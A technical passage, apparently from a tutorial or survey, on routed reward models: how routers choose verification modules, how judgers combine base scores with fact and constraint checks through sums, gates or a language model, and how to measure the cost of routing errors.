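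The biography example shows why one pair per prompt isn't enough. In this pair, the constraint check decided which response was better, so the label would leave out the fact check. Another pair of biographies might both stay under 100 words and differ only in the height they give, so the fact check would be needed to separate them. Using several pairs per prompt also makes an irrelevant module less likely to look useful by chance. When such a module favours one response, it picks the better one about half the time, but it will do so on five independent pairs in a row only about 3% of the time.

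The classification loss would suit these labels, but the ranking loss wouldn't, because it assumes that the system selects only one module. With the classification loss, each module would get its own predicted probability of being needed, and the system would run every module above some threshold. If no module reached the threshold, the system would use only the base reward model. The encoder should take only the prompt as input, unlike BayesianRouter's, so that all 32 candidates in best-of-n sampling go through the same checks.

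Collecting the correctness records would take a lot of computation. At two searches per pair, running RewardAgent's fact check on 50,000 pairs would need 100,000 searches. Training the router to copy the decisions of a strong prompted router, like RewardAgent's but on a newer model, would take much less. The trained router would also copy that router's mistakes, such as sending almost every request to the fact check. Correctness records can show that a check isn't helping, even on prompts where it seems relevant.

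The labels apply only to the modules used to produce them. If a developer replaces a weak fact checker with a better one, a router trained on the old labels will avoid it on prompts where it would now help. The developer would have to run the new fact checker to update the labels, but could reuse the stored results from the other modules. A change to the judger's weights would require new labels but no new module runs.

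The test set should include prompts from sources that the router never trained on, because BayesianRouter lost most of its advantage on such prompts. It should also keep the pairs that every set of modules gets wrong. The trained router should have to beat both a prompted router and the policy of running every module on every prompt, which needs no training data.

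## Combining the results into one reward

Once the chosen modules have run, each response has a base score and some check results, often on different scales. The judger combines these into a single reward, or at least a verdict on which response is better. For RewardAgent, Peng and colleagues used a weighted sum with $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ set to 1.

### A sum for the Qomolangma pair

Suppose ArmoRM scores the long, inaccurate biography (A) slightly higher than the short, accurate one (B). In the fact check, A gets 4 out of 10 and B gets 9, and the judger divides these grades by 10.

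| Term | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM score | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Fact check | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Constraint check | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.54 | 2.02 |

B wins by 1.48 points. The checks give B a 1.5-point lead, and ArmoRM reduces that lead by only 0.02. A would win only if $\lambda$ were above 75.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A term's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. Constraint-check scores can differ by a full point, while ArmoRM's scores probably differ by a few hundredths, judging by its training method, although RLHFlow's model card gives their range as 0 to 1.

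In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained the last part of ArmoRM with the Bradley–Terry formula. They first multiplied the scores by a learned factor that started at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.01 between two responses' scores means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 0.03 means a 95% chance. One step on the fact check's ten-point scale becomes 0.1 after division by ten, so it outweighs a strong preference from ArmoRM.

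ArmoRM therefore acts mostly as a tie-breaker in RewardAgent. This suits the benchmarks, which define the better response by its accuracy or by how well it follows constraints, and it comes close to the fixed order that Tan and colleagues recommend, with style last. But this role depends on ArmoRM's narrow scale. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model has no such limits, so a 95% preference for A would appear as a three-point lead. With all weights still at 1, A would beat B by 1.5 points. Anyone who replaces ArmoRM with a newer reward model has to set the weights again.

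The scale of the fact check can also change which response wins, but Peng and colleagues don't explain how they convert its grades from 1 to 10 into the range from 0 to 1. Leaving ArmoRM's score aside, suppose one response breaks the word limit and gets a fact grade of 9, while another keeps to the limit and gets a 7. If the judger adds the raw grades, the first response wins 9 to 8. If it divides them by 10 first, the second wins 1.7 to 0.9. Anyone who reuses the released code should check which conversion it applies before changing the weights.

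One way to set the weights is to fit them to labelled preference pairs, again with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\lambda\,\Delta r_{\mathrm{RM}} + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\,\Delta a_i\Big)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's. With two modules there are only three numbers to fit, so a few hundred pairs would probably be enough. The fit corrects for differences in scale and gives less weight to an unreliable module, because that module's results predict the labels poorly. The labels need to come from people who checked the facts, because if annotators overlooked errors, the fit will treat the fact check as noise.

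### Reward levels differ between prompts

Each module that runs can add at most one point, so the highest possible reward depends on the prompt. An excellent Qomolangma biography can score just over 2. The request for a cat's name triggers no checks, so even a perfect answer gets only its ArmoRM score, perhaps 0.15.

This is a problem when a developer compares rewards across prompts. Suppose the developer keeps every response with a reward above 1 as training data. A biography full of false claims could get 0.12 from ArmoRM, 0.1 from the fact check and 1 for staying under 100 words. Its total of 1.22 would get it into the training set, while every suggestion for the cat's name would be left out. The average reward over a batch is also misleading, because it rises when the batch contains more prompts with checks.

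The difference cancels out in comparisons within one prompt. Adding a point to all 32 candidates doesn't change which one is best, or which responses are chosen and rejected for DPO. Reinforcement learning methods that subtract each prompt's average reward also remove the shift, but they don't remove differences in spread. The two biographies are 1.48 points apart and two cat names might be 0.02 apart, so without further scaling the prompts with checks will dominate training.

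Dividing the sum by the total weight only partly helps. Response B would get 2.02 / 3 = 0.67, still far above the best cat name, because ArmoRM's scores use a small part of the range from 0 to 1. The builder first has to put the base score on a comparable scale, for example by converting it to a percentile among many responses.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

With fixed weights, a wrong date counts the same in a history answer as in a short story. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judger could adjust its weights to the prompt, as ArmoRM does internally, but they leave this to future work.

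ArmoRM's gate is a small neural network. It reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and produces a weight $g_i$ for each of the 19 ratings $r_i$, one of which is verbosity. None of the weights is negative, and they add up to 1. The score is:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \rho_i\, r_{\mathrm{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

The subtraction is needed because most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so any mixture of them would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues chose each $\rho_i$ so that the corrected rating did not correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset. They trained the gate on preference pairs and left the rest of the model unchanged. They intended the gate to weight safety heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it asks for help with mathematics.

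ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model it was built from. The two models differ in both the separate ratings and the gate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of prompt-dependent weights.

The learned weights can also be hard to justify. In RLHFlow's example, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", yet code complexity gets the largest coefficient, 0.20, while instruction following gets 0.08. Such a gate may still predict preferences well, since the ratings overlap, but a developer can't easily explain the result to a user. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting reward models, warns that any single summary of ArmoRM's weighting would be misleading because the weights change with the prompt.

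A gate for a routed system could use the same design, with one weight for the base score and one for each module. It should take only the prompt as input. In *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for sequences of states and actions, the gate's weights depend on the sequence being scored. If a judger did this with chat responses, two answers to the same prompt would get different weights, and a response could raise its reward by shifting weight away from a check it fails.

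### Gates that cap or cancel the reward

When the reward is a sum, a strong result on one term can make up for a failure on another. A different kind of gate prevents this by capping the reward, or setting it to zero, when a response fails a required check. The clearest published examples come from tests of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software.

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, built 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in a business software system. Programs inspect the records an agent leaves behind and return PASS, FAIL or NA (not applicable) for each check. The reward runs from 0 to 100:

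$$R = Z\,\big(0.25\,c + K\,(0.15\,h + 0.60\,o)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the percentage of applicable constraint checks that pass, $o$ measures how close the plan comes to the best possible one, and $h$ is the percentage of applicable record-keeping checks that pass. $K$ is 1 if every applicable constraint check passes and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is normally 1, but a few conditions, called hard zeros, set it to 0. An agent that passes 14 of 15 constraint checks gets 23.3 points, however good its plan is otherwise, while an agent that passes all 15 can get 100.

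The hard zeros apply to tasks where doing nothing would otherwise earn points. For example, some tasks ask the agent to repair a broken supply plan while changing as little as possible, and an agent that left the plan broken would earn points for changing nothing. Similarly, an empty chat response obeys a 100-word limit and contains no false claims, so a routed system also needs to check that the response attempts the task.

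For the Qomolangma pair, a builder could let the checks supply a quarter of the reward and the base reward model the rest, counting the base model's score only if a response passes both checks. Let $c$ be the share of checks passed and $s$ the ArmoRM score as a percentile, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The reward is then $0.25c + 0.75s$ if $c = 1$, and $0.25c$ otherwise. The fact check needs a pass mark, such as a grade of 8. A fails both checks and gets 0. B passes both and gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. A shorter version of A with the same wrong height would pass one check and get 0.125, even if ArmoRM gave it the highest score.

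Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, used a stricter rule for 50 simulated banking tasks. Each task has weighted requirements, and some are mandatory. For tasks with a single instruction, the reward is:

$$r = G \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The verdict $v_i$ is 1 if the agent meets requirement $i$ and 0 if not. $G$ is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement that applies and 0 otherwise. In tasks with a simulated colleague, half of the reward comes from the weighted requirements and half from the share of code checks passed, and the total is again multiplied by $G$.

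The choice of mandatory requirements matters more than the weights. In one task, agents divided $40,000 among three business partners. Some paid one partner $165 too much and got 0, because the correct division was mandatory. In another, agents overwrote a note and lost a fact about an earlier review. Preserving that fact wasn't mandatory, so an otherwise perfect attempt kept 93% of its reward.

Of all 1,600 attempts, 812 got zero, 658 got full reward and only 130 fell in between. This nearly binary reward is acceptable for reporting how often agents complete their tasks. But it can leave many responses tied when used to choose among 32 candidates, and the language model learns nothing from a training group in which every response gets zero. All 32 attempts at one of the banking tasks got zero.

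A gate also magnifies the errors of its checks. If ten mandatory checks each independently fail a good response 3% of the time, a good response has a 26% chance of losing its reward. Averaging the ten results would lower its reward by only 3% on average. Gates work best with checks that rarely fail a good response, such as a tested program that looks for a required keyword. A fact check like VeriScore, which is wrong on a third of the claims it rejects, is better used as one term in a sum.

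A builder can give the checks priority and still avoid ties with a formula such as $0.9p + 0.1s$, where $p$ is the share of checks passed and $s$ is the base score between 0 and 1. With up to eight checks, passing one more adds at least 0.11, while the base score adds at most 0.1, so the base score affects the ranking only among responses that pass the same number of checks. Rana and Ivanov use a stricter version for plans with two goals, in which cost counts for the last tenth of the plan's score only if the plan fully achieves the main goal.

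### Inapplicable, failed and missing checks

If a prompt sets no word limit, a length check has nothing to test. A plain sum adds 0 in this case, just as it does when a response fails the check. Treating the two cases alike does no harm as long as the same checks apply to every response to the prompt, but it can be a serious problem in a percentage or a gate.

Rana and Ivanov leave NA results out of both the number of passes and the total. If a task lists ten constraint checks, six apply, and the agent passes all six, then $c = 100$. Counting the other four as failures would lower $c$ to 60, and the gate would cap perfect work at 15 points. Counting them as passes would give an agent that failed one of the six a score of 90 instead of 83, understating the failure.

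Rupawalla also drops inapplicable requirements from both the numerator and the denominator. A component with nothing to measure scores 1, so in a task with a simulated colleague and no applicable code checks, an agent that earned 60% on the weighted requirements would get 80%. Scoring only the weighted requirements would give 60% and make the result easier to compare with other tasks.

Which requirements apply can differ between attempts at the same task. Some banking requirements depend on a message from the simulated colleague, and in one task GPT-6.1 Sol received the relevant request in only five of its eight attempts. It is fair to excuse the other three attempts from that requirement, since the agent never received the request. But for a chat response, the prompt alone should determine what applies, so that a language model can't avoid the fact check by writing nothing substantive.

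A result can also be missing because the search timed out or the code crashed, even though the check applies. Anchor's three labels don't include a separate one for this case, so a routed system should add a fourth, such as ERROR. The table shows what can go wrong under each rule if the builder doesn't plan for missing results.

| Rule | Check doesn't apply to the prompt | Check crashes on one response |
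|---|---|---|
| Sum | Adds 0 for every response, which is harmless within the prompt | A default of 0 can cost the response a full point |
| Average of checks | Lowers every average if counted as a failure | Leaving it out can hide a failure and raise the average |
| Gate | Caps every response if counted as a failure | Counting it as a failure caps a good response; ignoring it may let a violation through |
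| Language model | The model may see a fault where there is none | The model may read the gap as evidence for or against the response |

Inapplicable checks cause no problems if the judger drops them before combining the results. If a check crashes, the judger should retry it and, if it crashes again, drop it for every response to the prompt, unless a response caused the crash.

### Letting a language model decide

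Findeis and colleagues use no weights. Instead, a language model reads all the tool results, writes out its reasoning and gives the verdict. The model can treat a wrong height in a biography as more serious than a wrong middle name, and it can read that a search found no evidence rather than receiving only a 0. It also doesn't need a failed unit test and a list of doubtful claims to be scored on a common scale.

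This judger picks a winner but gives no score, so ranking 32 candidates takes many comparisons. It can also reject good evidence or accept bad evidence. On simple programming tasks, where ordinary judges based on GPT-4 models already agreed with the correct labels more than 97% of the time, adding the tools lowered agreement by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that noise from running the code may be the cause. In 18 of the 30 errors they inspected on general chat and safety comparisons, the model chose the wrong response both with and without tools.

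In Bank-World, a language model decides whether an agent met each requirement. In the single-instruction tasks, a failed code check can force the verdict to "no", but a passed check doesn't force it to "yes". The need for the model's judgement is clearest in one of the tasks with a simulated colleague, where the agent has to ask how much money a customer wants to keep for payroll. In a test case, an agent guessed the correct $6,000 without asking. All the code checks passed because the final balances were right, but the language model correctly failed the attempt.

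The same arrangement would suit the Qomolangma prompt. A program would count the words and could reject a response outright, while a language model would weigh any errors in the fact-check results. If the builder needs a numerical score, the model can grade each response, though its grades will be less stable than the word count.

### A useful answer with a small error

The rules differ most when the more accurate response is the less useful one. Suppose response C to the Qomolangma prompt reads "Qomolangma is a mountain in Asia. It is 8,849 metres high." Response D is a lively 98-word biography that dates the first ascent to 1954 instead of 1953. Both are within the word limit. C gets a fact grade of 10 and D gets 7, while ArmoRM scores C at 0.06 and D at 0.14.

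With equal weights, C wins by 2.06 to 1.84. D wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.75, so the outcome depends on a weight that Peng and colleagues set to 1. The gate with a pass mark of 8 favours C more strongly. If C's ArmoRM percentile is 0.1, C gets 0.325 and D gets 0.125, and no improvement in D's writing can close the gap. Prompt-dependent weights or a language model could favour D only if the training pairs or judging instructions make clear that a biography should be informative.

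Most people who asked for a biography would probably prefer D. For a question about the dose of a medicine, a short correct answer is clearly better than a helpful one with the wrong number. A gate on all factual errors treats both cases the same. It also favours short answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims contains an error 4% of the time, and one with 20 claims contains an error 33% of the time.

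A more sensible gate would cover only errors in what the user mainly asked for, and leave smaller errors to the sum. C needs a separate check, such as the one Guo and colleagues use to test whether a response does what the user wanted. With both changes, C would fail the gate because it is hardly a biography, and the wrong year would lower D's reward, but D would still win.

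## Measuring what wrong routing costs

Every rule for combining results assumes that the right modules ran. A router can break this assumption in three ways:

- A missed check: the router leaves out a module that the prompt needs.
- A needless check: the router runs a module that doesn't apply to the prompt.
- A wrong check: the router runs one module where the prompt needed a different one.

### What each error does to a pair of responses

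Suppose again that ArmoRM gives the long, inaccurate Qomolangma biography (A) 0.14 and the short, accurate one (B) 0.12. The fact check gives A 0.4 and B 0.9, the constraint check gives A 0 and B 1, and all weights are 1. The table shows the total scores for each choice of modules. The last column replaces A with a version cut to 96 words that still has the wrong height and the same ArmoRM score.

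| Modules that run | A against B | Shortened A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.54 to 2.02, B wins | 1.54 to 2.02, B wins |
| Fact check only | 0.54 to 1.02, B wins | 0.54 to 1.02, B wins |
| Constraint check only | 0.14 to 1.12, B wins | 1.14 to 1.12, A wins |
| Neither | 0.14 to 0.12, A wins | 0.14 to 0.12, A wins |

The original A has two faults, and either check is enough to reject it. A router could skip one check on every such pair without losing accuracy. The shortened A has only one fault, so skipping the fact check changes the winner. A test set full of responses with several faults will therefore make a router look better than it is.

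This prompt needs both of RewardAgent's modules, so only a third module, such as a maths checker, could add a needless check. If the maths checker scored A half a point higher for no good reason, B would still win by 0.98. Such noise does more harm when no other check applies. Two suggestions for a cat's name might be 0.02 apart on ArmoRM's scale. A needless fact check that grades them 7 and 6 adds a difference of 0.1, which outweighs the 0.02 and decides the winner.

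Suppose the router runs the wrong check, using the maths checker on the shortened A and on B instead of the fact check. If the checker finds no fault in either, the shortened A wins by 0.02, as it would if the router had only missed the fact check. The system has also spent compute on a useless check, which could have added noise.

### Oracle routing in RewardAgent

To measure how these errors affect accuracy, oracle routing replaces the router's choices with the experimenter's and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Peng and colleagues ran only the factuality module on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and only the constraint module on IFBench. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the size of each benchmark.

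| Version | RM-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, own router | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, oracle routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, own router | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle routing | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |
| Size | 774 comparisons, 129 prompts | 154 pairs | 444 pairs |
| Standard error of one score (points) | 1.5 to 4 | about 4 | about 2 |

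Oracle routing gained 1.9 to 3.6 points with GPT-4o mini. With Llama 3 8B, it gained 13.1 points on RM-Bench and 20.2 on JudgeBench, but only 1.6 on IFBench.

This oracle assigns one module to a whole benchmark instead of choosing for each prompt, so it isn't the same as a perfect router. An IFBench request for a short biography would get no fact check, even though the user would want the facts to be right. Skipping that check doesn't lower the score on IFBench, where the labels depend only on constraints. The oracle in effect uses information about what each benchmark's labels reward, which a router reading a user's prompt doesn't have. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving out checks that would be useful in practice.

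### Which differences could be chance

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the GPT-4o mini version on JudgeBench, it is 3.8 points. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part from 154 to 770 pairs to test whether the smaller set was big enough, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by about this much, from 50.65% to 46.49%. The ranking of the judges stayed the same.

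The standard error for RM-Bench is a range because its comparisons share responses. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that each prompt has three right and three wrong responses, and each right response is compared with each wrong one. Three of these nine comparisons are normal and three are hard. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues count 129 prompts in the released chat part, which makes 387 normal and 387 hard comparisons. (Liu and colleagues give 183 chat prompts in their text, but RewardAgent's percentages fit the smaller number.) The standard error would be about 1.5 points if a prompt's six normal and hard comparisons were independent, and about 4 points if they always had the same result.

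Routed and oracle scores come from the same pairs, so the best test would count the pairs on which the two runs differ. Peng and colleagues don't publish results for individual pairs, but the net changes can be calculated. With oracle routing, the GPT-4o mini version got three more pairs right on JudgeBench, which could easily be chance. It got nine more right on IFBench, which would exceed two standard errors only if the two runs differed on about 20 pairs or fewer. Oracle routing raised all three scores, so GPT-4o mini's routing errors probably did reduce accuracy, but by an uncertain amount.

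Llama's gains from oracle routing on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are too large to be chance. On JudgeBench, oracle routing gained about 31 of the 154 pairs. With its own router, the Llama system scored 52.9% there, below the 55.5% it scored when plain Llama scores replaced both modules. That gap is only four pairs, so the modules may have done no net harm, but with this router they clearly didn't help. The factuality module worked well alone, so the poor routed score is probably due more to the router than to gaps in Llama's knowledge.

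The published results don't show which error the Llama router made. It may have missed the fact check on many questions. It may also have added needless constraint checks, since exam questions often prescribe an answer format and the router's prompt lists format as a reason to run that check. A failed constraint can lower a response's score by a full point, as much as ten steps on the fact check's scale, because the fact check's score is divided by ten. Replacing the constraint module with a plain Llama score raised JudgeBench accuracy from 52.9% to 57.5%, which suggests that needless checks did some harm. But 57.5% is far below 73.1%, so missed fact checks may well explain more of the gap.

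Under oracle routing, the Llama version beat the GPT-4o mini version by about three points on each of the two factual benchmarks, even though GPT-4o mini is the stronger model and ran the same four steps. The differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment before relying on the exact size of the Llama gains.

Results on IFBench also suggest that the router calls for needless factuality checks. Switching the source of evidence to Google search affects only the factuality module, so the scores should have stayed the same if the router had kept that module off IFBench prompts. With GPT-4o mini, they fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on simple pairs, rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on normal pairs and fell from 78.0% to 76.1% on hard pairs. Those are net changes of 5, 15 and 5 pairs, so at least 25 of the 444 verdicts flipped. With Llama 3 8B, at least nine did.

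Either the router sent many of these prompts to the fact check, or the results vary from run to run even when nothing changes. Both are plausible. The requests came from real users, and many probably asked for information, which the router's broad description of the fact check would cover. Running the same version twice with the same source would have distinguished these explanations. In either case, when 25 verdicts flip for a reason unrelated to constraints, a nine-pair gain from oracle routing is hard to interpret.

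### Gains and losses in the Evaluation Agent

Findeis and colleagues tested their Evaluation Agent both on prompts that suit its tools and on prompts that don't, so their results show how routing works on each kind. On suitable prompts, the router rarely fell back on the ordinary judge.

The gain from tools on those prompts varied widely. With the ArenaHard judge, accuracy rose from 38% to 72% on hard programming problems but only from 78% to 80% on long factual answers. On RewardMATH, a set of 483 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.6%. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the ArenaHard judge did better alone than any version with tools, so even perfect routing doesn't help when a module is no better than the judge.

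The other test used 1,554 pairs from RewardBench's chat and safety categories. The system used tools on 26.1% of them, or about 406 pairs, and fell back on the ordinary judge for the rest. Overall accuracy fell by up to about two points, depending on the judge. If the whole loss came from the pairs where tools ran, a two-point drop means about 31 extra errors among those 406, which lowers accuracy on them by 7.7 points. The overall drop looks small mainly because the ordinary judge handled the other pairs.

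Findeis and colleagues then inspected 30 pairs on which the system had used tools and chosen the wrong response. In nine, it had used an unsuitable tool, for example by fact-checking the answers to a harmful request that the language model should refuse. In 18, the ordinary judge had also chosen wrongly. Six pairs were in both groups, so in only three pairs had the system used an unsuitable tool when the ordinary judge alone would have been right. The nine pairs outside both groups followed no clear pattern.

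So better routing would have fixed few of these 30 errors. But the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the tools corrected the judge. The harmful requests needed a test of whether the response should be a refusal, rather than a fact check, but no module did this. Findeis and colleagues suggest adding one, which could matter a lot on this test set because 740 of its 1,554 pairs concern safety. Until then, the router's best choice for a harmful request is to fall back to the ordinary judge, although that judge also got six of these cases wrong.

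### When an extra module pays for itself

Whether a module is worth adding depends on how many prompts it suits, as well as on how much it helps them. Let:

- $s$ be the share of prompts that the module suits;
- $h$ be the router's hit rate, the share of suitable prompts on which it runs the module;
- $f$ be the false-activation rate, the share of other prompts on which it runs the module anyway;
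- $G$ be the average gain in accuracy when the module runs on a suitable prompt;
- $L$ be the average loss when it runs on any other prompt.

The change in overall accuracy is then:

$$\Delta = s\,h\,G - (1-s)\,f\,L$$

The module pays for itself when $\Delta$ is above zero, which happens once $s$ exceeds the break-even share:

$$s^{*} = \frac{fL}{hG + fL}$$

Findeis and colleagues measured the gains on suitable prompts using the full system with its router, so those gains already equal $hG$. The two-point loss on general prompts is $fL$. For hard programming problems, $s^{*} = 2/(34+2)$, or about 6%. The table compares this with the other gains for the ArenaHard judge.

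| Prompts the tools suit | Gain (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 34 | 6% |
| RewardMATH | 4.6 | 30% |
| Long factual answers | 2 | 50% |

A service with 10% hard programming questions would gain from the tools, while one with 10% factual questions would lose. The break-even share depends on the judge as much as on the module. With the minimal GPT-4o prompt, the gain on factual questions was 18 points, so the break-even share would be only 10%. Improving the judge's prompt therefore raises the share of factual questions a service needs before the fact check improves its overall results.

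These shares are rough estimates. The two-point loss is the worst among the judges tested, and it comes from all three tools together, so attributing all of it to one tool overstates that tool's break-even share. The 34-point gain is unusually large because the judge started below chance. Against a judge that guessed at random, the gain would be 22 points and the break-even share about 8%.

The definition of a suitable prompt also needs care. On simple programming tasks, which ordinary judges already handled almost perfectly, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. If a share $q$ of programming prompts are hard and the rest incur the full nine-point loss, the average gain is $34q - 9(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 21%. A code module could therefore lower accuracy on a service whose users ask only easy programming questions. The router should instead choose the module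 based on whether running the code is likely to reveal something the judge would miss.

When few prompts suit a module, false activations matter more than misses. Suppose 5% of prompts are hard programming problems. The tools then gain 1.7 points from those and lose 1.9 from the rest, for a net loss of 0.2. A stricter router that halved the false activations would recover 0.95 points. If it also missed a tenth of the programming problems, it would lose only 0.17, and the module would have a net gain of about 0.6 points.

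The same arithmetic applies to wasted computation. If 5% of prompts are suitable and the false-activation rate is 26%, about five in six runs of the module are needless. A builder who pays for searches or sandboxes can subtract that cost from $\Delta$, which raises the break-even share further.

The formula treats each module separately, but in a weighted sum, a needless constraint check can cancel the benefit of a correct fact check on the same prompt. With more than two or three modules, it is safer to measure the accuracy of the whole system with and without a new module.

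### Checks that give every response the same result

Some wrong checks add no noise because they return the same verdict whatever the response. In *ORACLE*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2026) measured how such checks affect a learning system. The system, which is unrelated to oracle routing despite its name, sends each task to either a larger language model or a cheaper, smaller one, then checks the outcome and learns which model to prefer for similar tasks.

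In one condition, the system checked every task with a program designed for software patches. A customer-service task produces no patch, so the program reported failure even when the agent had served the customer perfectly. In the other, the system chose a check to match the type of task. The table shows how many points each condition gained over choosing between the two models at random.

| Tasks | Patch check for everything | Matched check |
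|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software patches) | +17.9 | +17.9 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −0.2 | +8.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | +0.1 | +9.9 |

The patch check failed both models on every task it couldn't read, so the system learned nothing about which model was better at those tasks. The matched checks came within half a point of the best fixed check for each type of task.

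In a reward model that adds up scores, a module that gives every response the same score doesn't change their ranking. But the check that was needed is missing, so the ranking depends on the base reward model alone. Wrong routing does more harm when the module is a gate that responses must pass to earn any reward. If a biography had to pass a software test, for example, every response would get zero.

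The builder can easily look for this failure by counting, for each type of prompt, how often a module gives all candidates for a prompt the same score. A high count may only mean that all the candidates are good, so the next step is to give the module one response that should pass and one that should fail. If both get the same score, the module doesn't suit that type of prompt or is broken.

ORACLE turns five example requests for each check into lists of numbers and averages them. It then gives a new task the check whose average is most similar to the task's own list. This method picked the right check for 97% to 99% of held-out tasks in the three groups above. With only one example per check, accuracy on the command-line tasks fell to 76%.

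Those three groups are easy to tell apart because they come from different benchmarks with distinctive wording. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) shows that high accuracy on such a test can be misleading. Its router chooses among add-ons that specialise a language model for different fields, and it was right on 98.3% of 60 handwritten queries that clearly signalled their field. On benchmark queries, accuracy stayed at 93% to 97% where words such as "redact" or "grep" identified the field, but it collapsed on function-calling queries, none of which contained any of the add-on's keywords. A router that looks for phrases like "at most 100 words" faces the same difficulty with a request like "Tell me about Qomolangma, but keep it short enough for a postcard".

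### Results with stronger models

RewardAgent's published routers run on small models from 2024, so a current model might eliminate most of the loss from wrong routing. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the oracle experiment with a current model, but several provide indirect evidence.

*Skill-RM* reran RewardAgent with Qwen3.5-27B, a much stronger language model, and compared it with the same model as an ordinary judge:

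| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent with Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 80.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as an ordinary judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |

The routed system was slightly ahead on RewardBench 2 and far behind on the other two. These are the full benchmarks, which include mathematics, code and, on RM-Bench, safety prompts. RewardAgent has no suitable module for these prompts, so the right choice on many of them would be to run no module and rely on the base reward model. Without an oracle condition, the comparison can't separate the effect of wrong routing from that of missing modules or poor weights. It does show that using a stronger language model inside the same design doesn't guarantee a better result than using that model alone.

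*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of the Llama version on full benchmarks, with a similar pattern. The system scored 64.9% on RM-Bench, below the 67.7% that ArmoRM gets alone, and 51.9% on JudgeBench, close to guessing. Its RM-Bench chat score of 60.0% is hard to reconcile with the 66.4% that Peng and colleagues report, because the full benchmark adds easy comparisons, in which style favours the right answer, and these should have raised the score. The rerun may have differed from the original in some detail, which is another reason for a builder to measure routing on a working copy of the system instead of relying on published figures.

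An experiment in *Skill-RM* comes closer to measuring how much irrelevant checks lower a judge's scores. Putting a whole collection of rubrics, checklists and tools into the prompt lowered Qwen3.5-27B's average on the three benchmarks from 83.9% to 81.0%. Letting the judge select what it needed, by following a written procedure, raised the average to 86.2%. The gap widened when the collection also included material for the individual example, such as a reference answer. The judge then averaged 82.0% with everything in the prompt and 89.1% with selection. Selection helped even though the judge could in principle have ignored irrelevant text. But the procedure also told the judge how to record and weigh evidence, which may explain some of the improvement.

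Research on tool use gives more direct estimates of current false-activation rates, although it studies models that answer questions, not routers for reward models. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports tests in which every available tool was irrelevant. Leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate for open models reached 37.5%. If each needless run still lost 7.7 points, the break-even share for the fact-checking tool would be 43% at a rate of 19.8% and 59% at a rate of 37.5%. The leading models would therefore improve only a little on the 26.1% that Findeis and colleagues measured.

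A stricter prompt tends to replace needless tool calls with missed ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on all tasks, including hard ones where the model needed the tool. Asking the model to reason before acting could also reduce accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the calls it intended to make but never made a valid one. In a router, this failure would look like a decision that no check applied.

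*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that GPT-5.5 both calls tools it doesn't need and skips some that it does. Several models used a calculator on nearly every arithmetic problem, even where it made the answer worse or changed nothing. The paper argues for checking case by case whether a tool was needed and whether the model called it, because overall accuracy doesn't show which error a model makes. Routers need the same case-by-case examination, since missed checks and needless checks require opposite corrections.

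### How to test a router

The test starts with a sample of real prompts, each with two responses. People carefully check facts and constraints, then label which response is better and which modules each prompt needs. Training statistics can't replace these labels. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what a developer observes during reinforcement learning with an automatic checker is, in general, not enough to detect the wrong answers the checker accepts. Their remedy also relies on auditing whether responses are correct.

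The builder then runs the router on every prompt and makes a confusion table for each module. Suppose 150 of 500 prompts need a fact check:

| | Router runs the fact check | Router leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check needed | 141 | 9 |
| Fact check not needed | 70 | 280 |

The hit rate is 141/150, or 94%, and the false-activation rate is 70/350, or 20%. When the router picks the wrong module, the prompt appears twice in such tables, as a miss for one module and a needless run for another, so it helps to count these prompts separately. If only 6% of prompts need a given module, a sample of 500 contains 30 of them, and a hit rate near 90% would have a standard error of 5.5 points. Adding more prompts that need the module improves the estimate of the hit rate, but the builder should leave the added prompts out when estimating the share $s$.

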